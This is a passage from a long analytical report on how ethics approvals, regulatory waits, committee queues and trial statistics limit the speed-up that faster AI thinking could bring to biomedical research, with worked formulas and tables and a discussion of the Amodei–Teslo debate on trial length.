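Giving some applications priority cut approval times the most, but if a committee marked every application as urgent, they would all be back in the same queue. Hiring reviewers takes longer and costs more, but it can shorten the wait for all applicants, and the shorter waits at the FDA and the MHRA lasted for years.

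Running steps in parallel helps only when each has enough staff, as Britain found when its combined review slowed in 2022. A change of law can remove a step, as in Australia, or stop a regulator from leaving an application unanswered, as in China. But the law doesn't explain why Britain differed from its neighbours in March 2020, or why the same British hospitals became faster in 2025. Most of the waiting in these cases depended on money, staff and the order of the work.

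Even with faster approval, the trials themselves still needed time. RECOVERY had to follow each patient for 28 days, and Moderna's volunteers had to wait four weeks for a second dose.

### Faster approval and worse evidence

Committees quickly approved many pandemic studies that taught doctors very little. Hanney and colleagues describe many trials that were too small or badly designed, never finished, or repeated one another. The FDA judged that the "vast majority" of registered trials of COVID-19 treatments could not produce useful results. Faster review didn't necessarily cause this, since a slow committee can also approve a trial that is too small. But each committee usually saw only its own applications, and Dutch reviewers complained that they had no overview of similar studies elsewhere. RECOVERY avoided the problem because it was one large trial and national officials steered patients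 towards it.

Scrutiny may also have weakened. In the Dutch survey, 19 of 21 committee representatives said their COVID-19 reviews were as good as usual, but only 13 said they were as strict, and four said they were less strict. The representatives were judging their own work, and most of the leniency concerned paperwork. Taylor and colleagues found that American boards still caught routine errors and raised some ethical concerns, but didn't compare these reviews with earlier ones.

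Close supervision after patients joined made up for RECOVERY's quick start. An independent committee with access to each patient's treatment assignment examined the results every two weeks at first, instead of the usual every six to twelve months. The MHRA asked the committee several times to suspend recruitment or hand over incomplete data on deaths. The committee resisted because stopping too early could have left doctors without a reliable answer.

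The trade-off is clearest in China's investigator-initiated trials, which are started by hospital doctors rather than companies. For some new treatments, including cell and gene therapies, these trials need the hospital's approval but not the drug regulator's review. HHS would like the same speed but concedes that the trials involve "some tradeoffs around oversight and quality control". A hospital that hopes to be first with a new therapy is also less independent than a regulator when it judges the risk. A company can use the results to decide early whether an idea is worth pursuing, but regulators may not accept them as proof, so the company may have to repeat the trial under stricter rules.

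## How much faster a project gets when only the thinking speeds up

An AI system that thinks a hundred times faster than a scientist will speed up a research project by less than that, because the experiments and approvals still take time. The overall gain depends mostly on how long they take.

### A formula for the overall gain

Hebenstreit and colleagues divide a project into time that AI can compress and time that it can't:

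Total time = compressible time ÷ acceleration + incompressible time

They apply this to a hypothetical three-year project, about as long as a PhD. It has 24 months of thinking, 9 months of laboratory work and 3 months of biology that nobody can hurry, such as waiting for cells to grow. In their most advanced scenario, AI does the thinking 100 times faster and robots do the laboratory work 25 times faster:

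24 ÷ 100 + 9 ÷ 25 + 3 = 0.24 + 0.36 + 3 = 3.6 months

The project takes a tenth of the original time. The biology, once a twelfth of the project, now makes up five-sixths of it.

Most of this gain depends on the robots. If only the thinking gets faster, the laboratory work and the biology still take 12 months, so the project takes 12.24 months, which is about three times as fast. Making the thinking instant would save only another week.

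Computer engineers call this ceiling Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967 when explaining why extra processors speed up a computer less than people expect. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the same reasoning to AI agents. If a fraction *p* of a job can go *N* times faster, then:

Gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *N*)

As *N* grows, the gain approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) and never passes it. Thinking makes up two-thirds of the example project, so faster thinking alone can't make the project more than three times as fast.

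The law also means that the exact figure of 100 hardly matters here. Hebenstreit and colleagues took that figure from tests of AI on single tasks, such as writing in 8 minutes an encyclopedia article that would take a human editor 10 to 40 hours. Whole projects may speed up less than single tasks. But if AI made the thinking only 20 times faster, the project would take 13.2 months, about a month longer than at 100 times.

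### Is ethics approval a kind of thinking?

The tenfold gain depends on Hebenstreit and colleagues counting ethics approval as thinking, which cuts a 50-day approval to half a day. Elsewhere they list ethics review among the institutional delays that may not shrink as technology improves, and cite average review times of 50 to 138 days. Liang instead treats regulatory approval as a separate delay, added to the thinking time however good the AI is.

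We can see how much the assumption matters by holding the approval at its present length. Counting 30 days to a month, a 50-day approval takes 1.67 months. Taking that out of the 24 months of thinking leaves 22.33 months to accelerate:

22.33 ÷ 100 + 9 ÷ 25 + 3 + 1.67 = 5.25 months

The gain falls from 10 times to 36 ÷ 5.25, or about 6.9. A 138-day approval takes 4.6 months and leaves 19.4 months of thinking:

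19.4 ÷ 100 + 9 ÷ 25 + 3 + 4.6 = 8.15 months

Now the gain is only 4.4 times, and the team spends longer waiting for approval than on everything else combined.

The table repeats the calculation for two weaker kinds of acceleration. The first row uses the doubling that Hebenstreit and colleagues thought possible with the AI of 2025.

| What AI speeds up | Approval speeds up with the thinking | Approval fixed at 50 days | Approval fixed at 138 days |
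|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking and laboratory work, both 2 times | 19.5 months (1.8 times) | 20.3 months (1.8 times) | 21.8 months (1.7 times) |
| Thinking only, 100 times | 12.2 months (2.9 times) | 13.9 months (2.6 times) | 16.8 months (2.1 times) |
| Thinking 100 times, laboratory work 25 times | 3.6 months (10 times) | 5.25 months (6.9 times) | 8.15 months (4.4 times) |

A fixed approval time barely affects a project that AI has made twice as fast, but it more than halves the gain in the most advanced scenario. The approval takes the same number of days in each row, while the rest of the project gets shorter.

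The medians of 50 days for local review and 138 days for central review are only a rough guide for a laboratory project, because they come from the brain injury study in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*.

### What eight researchers expected

Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight biomedical researchers who had each led a project published in a prominent journal, such as *Nature* or *Immunity*. The projects took an average of 72 months. Ethics approval and permits took about 2 of those months, less than any other task. Two researchers reported no time at all, and the most anyone reported was six months.

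With these averages, keeping approval time fixed makes little difference to the overall speed-up. If everything except the experiments became 100 times faster, the average project would be 3.5 times as fast. If approval still took as long as it does now, the project would be 3.2 times as fast.

However, the survey asked how long each task had been the team's main focus, so a team that applied for approval and spent the next three months analysing other data may have recorded almost no time for the approval. The low figure for approvals could mean that they were quick, or that researchers had plenty of other work to do while they waited. If AI did that other work in a day, more of the wait would delay the project.

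Seven of the eight researchers judged whether ethics approval could become 100 times faster. Four found this plausible, two thought approval could speed up even more, and one thought 100 times was too high. For designing experiments, by contrast, all seven who answered thought 100 times was too high.

In answering the question about ethics approval, respondents had to assume that "institutional processes also adapt" and that ethics committees had powerful AI and were trying to delegate work to it. Their answers therefore describe how fast review could be if committees changed, without predicting that they will. Five of the eight respondents also rated the need for human ethical judgement as a major limit on how much AI could speed up research.

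Seven respondents are too few to show what biomedical researchers in general think. Even if Hebenstreit and colleagues had picked them at random, four in seven would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 18% to 90%. They picked successful authors, who may have had better support with their applications than most scientists. One respondent also expected to be wrong about most of the predictions. The survey can show that some experienced researchers think AI could greatly speed up ethics approval, and it provides a few real project timelines to put into the formula.

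### Five experiments in a row

The formula treats a project as one block of thinking, one block of experiments and one wait. Real projects often alternate between thinking and experiments, because the result of one experiment determines the next. If each round needs its own approval, the waits add up.

In this example, a team runs five rounds of tests on mice. Each round takes 90 days of thinking and 30 days of experiment, both invented figures. An approval takes 49 days, the recent average for a new animal protocol at Washington University in St. Louis. The third row instead uses 29 days, the same university's figure for an amendment that goes to committee members.

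| Approvals needed | Total at today's speed | Total with instant thinking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 days | 150 days | 4 times |
| One for all five rounds | 649 days | 199 days | 3.3 times |
| One at the start, then an amendment before each later round | 765 days | 315 days | 2.4 times |
| A new approval for each round | 845 days | 395 days | 2.1 times |

Instant thinking saves 450 days in every row, but the proportional speedup is smaller in the lower rows because more waiting remains. When each round needs a new approval, the team spends 29% of the project waiting if thinking takes as long as it does today, and 62% if thinking is instant.

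The scope of an approval can matter more than its speed. If thinking took no time and the committee halved the time for each of the five separate approvals, the project would still take about 273 days. With a single approval covering all five rounds, granted in the ordinary 49 days, it would take 199 days.

A faster team might run more experiments instead of finishing early. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this counterpoint to Amdahl's law in 1988, and Liang cites it. Under a single approval, five rounds of experiments take 649 days at today's speed. A team with instant thinking could run 20 rounds in that time, but its work would probably go beyond what the approval covers before then.

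### When the wait costs nothing

An approval delays a project only if the team runs out of other work to do on it. Suppose the team applies for approval of its second round on the day the first experiment starts. At today's speed, it doesn't need the answer for 120 days, because it first has to do 30 days of experiment and 90 days of thinking, so a 49-day review causes no delay. If the team does this for every later round, only the first approval delays the project, which takes 649 days, the same as with a single approval.

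With instant thinking, the team needs the next approval as soon as the 30-day experiment ends, and has to wait another 19 days for it. The waits for the four later approvals add 76 days, so the project takes 275 days instead of 199. Applying early still shortens the wait but no longer eliminates it.

Applying early also requires the team to describe the second experiment before it knows the result of the first. That may be easy if the second experiment repeats the first in older mice, but it's much harder if the first is meant to show which of six genes to study. The team could write a separate application for each gene and use only one. With AI, writing the other five would take almost no work, but the reviewers would still have to read them.

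Another way to use the time is to run several projects at once. With instant thinking and a new approval for each round, a project uses the laboratory for 30 days out of every 79, so three such projects would keep it fully occupied. A university would get more discoveries each year, but no single project would finish sooner, so this wouldn't help a patient waiting for a particular treatment. The committee would also receive three times as many applications.

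### How faster researchers could lengthen the queue

A committee takes longer to approve a project when it has more applications to review, and the delay can grow much faster than the workload. The calculation so far leaves this out, because it assumes that approval takes 49 days however many applications the committee receives.

The simplest mathematical model of a queue shows why. It assumes that applications arrive at random, that the committee handles them one at a time, and that some take much longer than others. The average time from submission to decision is then:

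Mean time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

The table applies this to a committee that can handle 20 applications a month.

| Applications a month | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 days |
| 16 | About 8 days |
| 18 | 15 days |
| 19 | 1 month |
| More than 20 | Keeps growing |

If a committee can review 20 applications a month, an increase of less than a fifth, from 16 applications a month to 19, makes the average time to a decision four times as long. Applications arrive unevenly, and the committee can't use a quiet week to review applications that haven't arrived yet, so it needs spare capacity to catch up after a rush. If more than 20 arrive each month, it never catches up. At 24 a month, the backlog grows by four applications every month, so after a year a new applicant has 48 others ahead, or more than two months of work.

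Real committees don't follow this formula exactly, because they meet on set dates, can add meetings when they are busy, and spend part of each review waiting for the researcher to reply. But a little more work will still slow a nearly full committee sharply, and a little more capacity can speed it up just as sharply. If the committee with 19 applications a month could handle 24 instead of 20, its average time would fall from a month to six days. The extra capacity could come from more staff or from AI that helps the reviewers.

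Faster thinking could overload a committee even if no new researchers applied. Suppose all 16 monthly applications come from teams like the one in the illustration, which need a new approval for each round. At today's speed, each team applies every 169 days. With instant thinking, each would be ready to apply every 79 days, so together they would need about 34 approvals a month. Because the committee can give only 20, the teams could complete at most 20 ÷ 16, or 1.25, times as many rounds as before, rather than 2.1 times as many.

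### The flood of papers at arXiv

AI has already overloaded the volunteer moderators who check each paper before it appears on arXiv, a website where scientists post work before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions took eight years to roughly double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and two more years to roughly double again, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

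The effort of writing a paper used to limit how many anyone could submit. On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each person to two new submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and decides what authors who use AI should be allowed to do.

Because the queue is shared, the delay also affects people who didn't cause it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending in many low-quality papers, and that good papers could be delayed "for days or weeks as a result".

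The limit didn't immediately reduce the total. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the policy, but a limit on each person doesn't stop more people from submitting.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is letting its volunteers' time determine how much science enters the record, when AI has made it possible to do more. Rejected papers also count towards the limit of two a month, so a researcher loses one of those chances if a moderator wrongly rejects a good paper. SocArXiv, a similar website for the social sciences, had already gone further. It turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026).

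Ethics and animal committees may not face such a large increase. A paper costs almost nothing to submit, but an experiment needs money, staff and animals or patients, so researchers have little reason to seek approval for a study they lack the resources to run. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect the backlog to move to the laboratory bench when ideas become very easy to produce, unless laboratory capacity expands (*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, 2026). If laboratories fill up before committees do, the number of applications will stop rising. The ethics boards most at risk are probably those that review many surveys and medical record searches, because researchers using AI could do far more of those studies without a laboratory.

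## What AI can shorten inside the approval process

AI can check a trial's patient information sheet in about seven minutes, but the application may then wait weeks for a committee to meet. Most tests so far have measured how well AI reads and writes the documents. No study seems to have measured whether using AI speeds up approval.

### Fewer rounds of revision

Many applications go back to the researcher because of mistakes that software could catch. At Appalachian State University in North Carolina, over 80% of ethics applications need some editing, according to *Introducing the App State IRB AI Proofreading Tool*. In June 2025 the university's ethics board launched a tool that checks a draft for inconsistencies, unclear answers and signs that the study might be exempt. The researcher can then revise the draft before submitting it, but the university still requires the official review.

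UCSF and the software company Huron are working on a tool that flags gaps in applications for FDA-regulated research, according to UC Tech's *AI your IRB* (2025). *EthicAlly* (2025) describes an Austrian prototype that warns social scientists about objections a committee would probably raise.

Suppose 80% of applications need one round of changes, each round adds a week, and such a tool prevents half of the rounds. Approval would then come about three days sooner on average (0.8 × 0.5 × 7 = 2.8). That would be useful at Boston University Medical Campus, where the median full-board review takes 22 days, but would hardly matter at a university that takes 85 days. The tool would save more time where a correction would otherwise make a study miss a monthly meeting.

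AI can also write the application, but it may add its own mistakes. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) cites a preliminary review of 42 customised chatbots for ethics applications. Only four were specially trained for the job, and only five could describe what an ethics board does, which research it reviews and what a consent form normally needs. In *Leveraging AI Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Trial Proposals in Dermatology*, human scorers gave full marks to a proposal written by a person, which remained the standard for judging several AI-written ones. The most accurate AI model in that test was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

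For a new drug, faster writing saves a smaller share of the time, because the manufacturing work and animal tests still take months.

### Can AI review an application?

Staff check an application before the committee first sees it, which can take weeks. They spend much of that time comparing the documents with each other and with a list of requirements, so this is probably the stage where AI could most easily shorten a queue.

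*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested three AI models on 32 standard questions about whether the patient information sheets from six trial applications met the standards of Britain's Health Research Authority. Two assessors who did not know which model wrote each answer rated 78% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers "very good", compared with 57% for ChatGPT-4o and 45% for Microsoft Copilot. Claude took about 7 minutes on average and Copilot about 23. All three models invented some details, but Claude did so least often.

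A Japanese test shows how much a model's answers depend on its instructions. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, had GPT-4o extract key points from trial documents ten times. It described the study design correctly every time and the aims correctly eight times. It always listed the same two benefits to participants when given detailed instructions, but listed between three and eight when given ordinary ones. Some of the extra benefits were protections that any trial owes its participants, such as keeping personal information safe. A board weighs risks against benefits, so a padded list could make a study look better than it is. One person scored all the answers, and nobody compared them with a real committee's comments.

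In *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, Walsh and Mustafaraj compared human and AI reviews of a real proposal to collect YouTube and TikTok videos in which young girls discuss make-up. Two trained ethicists reviewed the proposal separately, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed it five times. The table lists some of the issues they raised.

| Issue | Human reviewers (of 2) | AI reports (of 10) |
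|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 2 | 10 |
| Participants who need extra protection | 2 | 10 |
| Reasons for not seeking consent | 1 | 10 |
| Harm to a community | 1 | 8 |
| Data security | 0 | 7 |
| Whether the methods can answer the question | 1 | 2 |
| Distress or other harm to the researchers | 1 | 1 |
| Whether this counts as research on people | 1 | 0 |

The ethicists raised twelve issues between them but agreed on only three, all of which appeared in every AI report. Ten of the twelve appeared in at least one AI report. By that measure, AI agreed with the ethicists about as well as they agreed with each other. But no AI report addressed whether the study counted as research on people. Answering that question can save the most time, because a study that doesn't count may need no ethics approval.

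This was one low-risk proposal, which the university's board approved as exempt, so we can't tell from it whether AI would notice a dangerous dose. Hosseini and colleagues describe another test, in which three chatbots considered ten ethics cases. The chatbots spotted conflicts of interest and vulnerable groups, but their assessments of risk were incomplete or inconsistent.

The University of Pittsburgh has tried using AI to check animal protocols for common errors before human experts review every application. On average, at least 80% of the errors it reported were real, but that figure doesn't measure how many it missed. The AI had trouble with tables, including those that classify drugs and the pain an animal may feel.

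The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones are probably more accurate. A better test would borrow the method that federal investigators used in 2009, when they sent review boards a study of a fictitious device. Researchers could plant serious dangers in realistic protocols, give the protocols to AI and to ordinary committees, and count how many of the dangers each catches.

Even an accurate AI reviewer might save less time than expected. Hosseini and colleagues point out that checking its work by hand is slow and could cancel out the time saved. They also worry that if one company's AI both writes and reviews an application, it may rate its own work too favorably. Confidentiality is another obstacle, because an animal protocol may include the animals' room numbers, and some laboratories face threats from activists. A university could run the AI on its own computers but would need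 technical staff to maintain it.

If these problems can be solved, overloaded boards would gain the most, though they would also receive more applications from researchers who use AI.

### AI inside the FDA

The FDA announced in May 2025 that it had finished testing AI to help its scientific reviewers and would introduce it across the agency. An official said tasks that once took three days now took minutes. In June the agency gave its staff a chatbot called Elsa. CNN reported the next month that employees found it useful for meeting notes and summaries, but that three said it had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. A reviewer who has to look up every study it cites may save little time. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said staff didn't have to use it.

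Those complaints are more than a year old, and the underlying technology has improved since. The FDA's staffing may now matter more. The agency had over 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 and was still recovering from a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). If AI made every reviewer 20% more productive but a fifth of the reviewers had left, the agency would get through 4% less work than before (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). AI could therefore be making reviewers more productive even if review times stay the same.

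In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the FDA's leaders had also made it unclear how fast the agency's AI strategy would proceed. The FDA has appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. FDA (2026) explains that the agency's documents now call AI "Super Intelligence" under an executive order.

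AI could shorten the FDA's 30-day waiting period without a new law, because the rules already let the agency clear a trial sooner. According to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials*, Makary said American companies take roughly 380 days to get from requesting a first FDA meeting to clearance, compared with 220 days in China. Even eliminating the 30-day wait would close less than a fifth of that gap.

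### The "dead time" between trials

In late April 2026 the FDA began following two cancer drug trials in real time, one of an AstraZeneca drug for lymphoma and the other of an Amgen drug for small cell lung cancer. Hospitals normally send results to the drug company, which analyses them and later submits them to the agency. In these trials, the FDA wants to see signs of harm or benefit as they emerge. Officials said they had already confirmed that they could receive signals from the AstraZeneca trial in real time, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time*.

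Makary told reporters that on average 45% of the time between a phase 1 trial and the application to sell the drug is "dead time", spent on paperwork and other administrative tasks. Removing all of it would make this stretch 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.55). Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, suggested that 20% to 40% of total trial time could be saved. Axios doesn't break down the 45%, so we can't tell how much of it goes to cleaning data and writing reports, which AI could speed up, and how much goes to waiting for an investor or a meeting.

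If most of the 45% is the company's own paperwork, this may be the easiest delay for AI to reduce, because a company doesn't need anyone's permission to write its reports faster. The other 55% includes recruiting and treating patients, and the FDA can't observe a tumour shrinking before it happens.

Real-time data can also mislead. If researchers test a useless drug five times as results accumulate, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance that the drug seems to work at least once is about 14%. Statisticians can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at each look, but everyone has to agree on the rule beforehand. The RECOVERY trial's oversight committee had a similar worry when it resisted giving the British regulator incomplete data on deaths.

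The FDA said in April that a wider pilot could start in the summer, and asked the public how AI might help with tasks such as choosing doses, recruiting patients and monitoring safety in early trials. It had received nearly 200 comments when the consultation closed on 29 June. Companies and academics asked the agency to clarify the pilot's purpose, set specific measures and goals, and consider matching its approach to other regulators', according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. These are reasonable requests. It will be hard to show that the pilot saved time if nobody decides in advance what to measure.

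American companies spend much of the 380 days preparing data, some of it unnecessary, and AI could help them work out what the FDA needs. Cooley, a law firm, therefore seems to go too far in arguing that the gap with Australia and China comes from the regulatory process itself and that no amount of AI can close it. But AI can't remove a requirement that the FDA chooses to keep.

### Why a faster draft may not mean a faster contract

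AI can compare a hospital's contract and a drug company's in minutes, list the differences and suggest wording that both have accepted before. It can also draft a budget from the protocol. But reading may be a small part of the time a negotiation takes.

Suppose a company and a hospital exchange five drafts of a contract, and each draft waits ten days for a lawyer, who then reads it in two hours. The negotiation takes about fifty days, but the reading takes only ten hours. Using AI to read this contract instantly would therefore save about a day. Most of the fifty days could disappear if AI also read all the other contracts waiting for lawyers, because each draft would then spend less time in the queue.

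AI would not remove real disagreements. When a children's hospital refused to let a company keep patients' data permanently, both sides understood the clause, so better drafting wouldn't have settled who should give way. AI could even prolong such disputes, because lawyers may object to more clauses if objecting takes no effort.

A hospital could save more time by deciding in advance which contract terms it will accept, as animal committees do for changes that a veterinarian can verify. For example, it could tell an AI system to agree to any limit on liability above a certain amount and send everything else to a lawyer. Someone with authority would still have to sign, but they would have far less to read. The hospital would also have to trust these rules, and a lawyer who might be blamed for a bad clause has little reason to propose them.

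### Decisions that the rules reserve for people

US rules don't forbid ethics boards (IRBs) from using AI, but they require board members to make the decisions. Under the Common Rule, the full board must review research at "convened meetings at which a majority of the members of the IRB are ...". For an expedited review, the chair can decide or pick one or more "experienced reviewers" from among the members. Universities can require more. CSU Bakersfield, for example, uses two experienced members.

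| Decision | Who makes it now | Could AI make it without a new rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Full ethics approval | A majority of members present at a meeting | No |
| Expedited ethics approval | The chair or an experienced member | No |
| Whether a study is exempt | The Common Rule generally leaves this to the institution | Possibly |
| Animal protocol | A qualified member or the full committee | No |
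| Biosafety approval | The committee, at a meeting | No |
| Stopping a drug trial before it starts | An FDA official | No |

AI could most plausibly act alone in deciding whether a study is exempt. At CSU Bakersfield, a coordinator already makes this decision without a committee member. In 2015 the federal government proposed an online tool that would have given researchers a valid exemption based on their answers to some questions, but it left the tool out of the final rule in 2017. Exempt studies already tend to get through quickly, though, so automating the decision would mostly free staff for other work.

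AI can support an ethics board's decision by summarising the application, checking the forms and searching past cases. In *Chat-IRB?*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues propose training AI on boards' own records for these tasks. One of them suggested in an interview with spiritofsciencepolicy that it could also ask a board to explain any planned decision that departs from earlier ones. Hosseini and colleagues would rather use AI after members have finished their own review, to look for anything they overlooked. This would protect members' independent judgement but add a step to the process.

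Hosseini and colleagues know of no case in which AI has voted on a committee, and they want the rules to bar it from voting or counting towards a quorum. They argue that people must be answerable for a decision that could injure someone. Journals can retract a bad paper after readers find the mistake, but outsiders rarely see an ethics application, so an error may stay hidden until it hurts a participant.

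One reply is that a human signature doesn't guarantee accountability. Federal officials inspect only a small share of ethics boards each year, and a tired board member may simply approve whatever the AI recommends. Hosseini and colleagues accept much of this. They note that editors and reviewers have let through AI-assisted papers that journals later retracted, and conclude that people need to be in charge of the decision and have the training and incentive to disagree with the AI. A university could also accept legal responsibility for its AI's decisions, as it does for its employees' mistakes. But an injured participant may want someone to explain why the risk seemed acceptable, and an AI's fluent explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

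Legitimacy is a separate concern. A biosafety committee must include at least two people from outside the institution who speak for the surrounding community. They help judge whether their neighbours would accept the risk, and even if an AI could judge this perfectly, the community would not have given it the authority to do so. This argument for human review is strongest for risky or contested research and weak for minor changes, such as correcting a phone number on a consent form.

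The argument from local knowledge is weaker. A safety plan that suits one laboratory may be wrong for another with older equipment or less experienced staff, and a general AI system won't have information about those differences. A distant single IRB doesn't have it either, so it relies on what each hospital reports. A hospital could give the same information to an AI system, though someone would have to check that it was true.

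AI might be more consistent than human committees, which often disagree about the same protocol. But if every board relied on the same model, a flaw in a protocol that the model missed would get past all of them. Critics quoted in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) also worry about excessive trust in AI and about how commercial review boards might use it. These boards compete on speed and charge for each review, so they have a reason to let AI do more of the judging than it should.

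People can stay in charge of approvals without taking weeks to decide. If AI prepared the documents properly, a board could hold a short video meeting every few days instead of a long one every month, and the current rules would allow it.

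## Whether these approvals would limit what AI can achieve

Approvals will probably delay many of the medicines that AI helps to invent. But even if trials needed no approval, researchers would still have to find out what a drug does to people, which can take years. Much of the dispute over AI and medicine is about how long this testing would take if the drugs were better.

### Amodei's case for fast progress

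Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He defined powerful AI as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

Amodei listed several limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world, missing data and "constraints from humans", such as legal requirements on clinical trials. He expected the human constraints to matter mainly at the trial stage. He argued that most progress in biology comes from a few new tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that many brilliant researchers could find such tools ten times as often.

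He agreed that bureaucracy slows trials unnecessarily, but blamed much of the slowness on the drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it does more good than harm. A drug that works very well needs less testing and gets through the regulator faster. He estimated a total of about a year per drug, with many drugs going through at once.

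Amodei's example was the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which took nine months and "arguably should have been approved in ~2 months". He gave no calculation. Nine months is roughly the time from Moderna's first volunteer to its authorisation. Approval two months after that first volunteer would have come in mid-May 2020, ten weeks before the company's main trial began, so regulators would have had to rely on animal tests and the antibodies in the first volunteers' blood. This vaccine turned out to work, so approving it then could have saved lives as fast as factories could make doses. But regulators have to choose a policy before they know which vaccines work, and the same policy would let through some that don't.

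Trial length matters to Amodei's prediction because researchers learn from each attempt, and he assumed that a treatment would need "a few tries". If that means three tries, one after another, they would take three years with one-year trials but fifteen with five-year trials, which is longer than the period his prediction covered.

Over a longer period, he expected AI to find ways round the human constraints, within ethical limits. It might help governments improve the trial system or set up places where trials involve less bureaucracy. It might also improve the science enough to make some trials unnecessary.

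### Teslo's reply

Amodei discussed trials again on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. In a critique, Teslo quotes him as speculating that trials will take one year. In the published transcript, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, supposes that they take a year, while Amodei says only that they will go much faster, "but not infinitely fast". The misattribution matters little because Amodei's essay gives about the same figure.

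Her main point is that a drug's chance of success is separate from the speed of its trial. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed, and better design could raise that share. But someone still has to ship the drug to hospitals and wait for the results, and a better drug doesn't make hospitals recruit patients any faster.

Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many women after menopause. Rats without ovaries lose bone in much the same way, so tests on them are an unusually good guide to how a drug will work in women. As a result, 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases, but only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

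Teslo blames the cost of the trials. Companies have had to show that a drug prevents fractures, which are uncommon and unpredictable even among women at high risk. A typical phase 3 trial therefore follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

A higher success rate can't do much to reduce what companies spend on phase 3 trials per successful drug. At a success rate of 83.7%, they spend an average of about $600 million to $1.2 billion on these trials for each drug that succeeds. If every drug succeeded, they would still spend $500 million to $1 billion, only 16% less.

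Cost may not be the only deterrent, since cheap older drugs already treat osteoporosis. But cancer research offers some support for Teslo's explanation. The FDA sometimes accepts a surrogate endpoint, an early marker such as a shrinking tumour that stands in for an outcome patients care about, like a longer life. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that the FDA accepted such markers in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. The two groups of cancers differ in other ways, so faster trials may explain only part of the gap. But slow trials plausibly affect which medicines companies look for, as well as when patients get them.

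### Permission, biology and statistics

Osteoporosis trials are slow and expensive mostly for reasons other than waiting for approval. A trial can take a long time because the researchers need permission, because bodies take time to respond, or because it takes many patients to tell a real effect from chance. Changing the rules can remove only the wait for permission, though people often blame regulation for all three. If a government let companies sell osteoporosis drugs without any evidence about fractures, nobody would know whether the drugs prevented them.

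The number of patients depends on how common the bad outcome is and how much the drug changes it. Suppose a trial compares two equal groups, and that *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of people who have the bad outcome without the drug and with it. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs roughly this many people:

7.85 × (*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)) ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

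The table gives the approximate number of people in each group for a common outcome and a rare one.

| Share of untreated people with the bad outcome | Drug prevents 10% of cases | Drug prevents 50% | Drug prevents 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,560 | 55 | 12 |
| 2% | 73,000 | 2,300 | 520 |

The first row supports Amodei. If half of the patients would otherwise die within a year, a trial needs more than 3,000 people to test a drug that prevents a tenth of the deaths, but about two dozen to test one that prevents nine-tenths.

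A reader commenting on Teslo's article at Asimov Press made a similar argument, that nobody would need a 15-year series of studies if every patient with a chronic disease were perfectly healthy a few months after taking a new drug. Teslo accepts that researchers can stop a trial early when the results are overwhelming, but she doesn't consider this a general solution.

The reader is right about diseases that patients already have and can visibly recover from. Trials of drugs to prevent a rare event are different, because most participants would have avoided the event anyway. In the second row, the trial needs about 1,000 people even if the drug prevents 90% of cases. If 2% is the share who break a bone over three years, the researchers could finish in one year by enrolling about 3,200 people instead, provided that fractures happen at a steady rate and the drug works at once. Much better drugs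 would make prevention trials much smaller or shorter, though still not as quick as the trial of a dramatic cure.

Safety testing is harder to speed up. If 1,600 people take the drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 530. And a one-year trial can't reveal a harm that takes five years to appear, however well the drug works. Ageing is the extreme case. Amodei accepts in a footnote that AI might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years without anyone knowing it yet.

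### Where the data would come from

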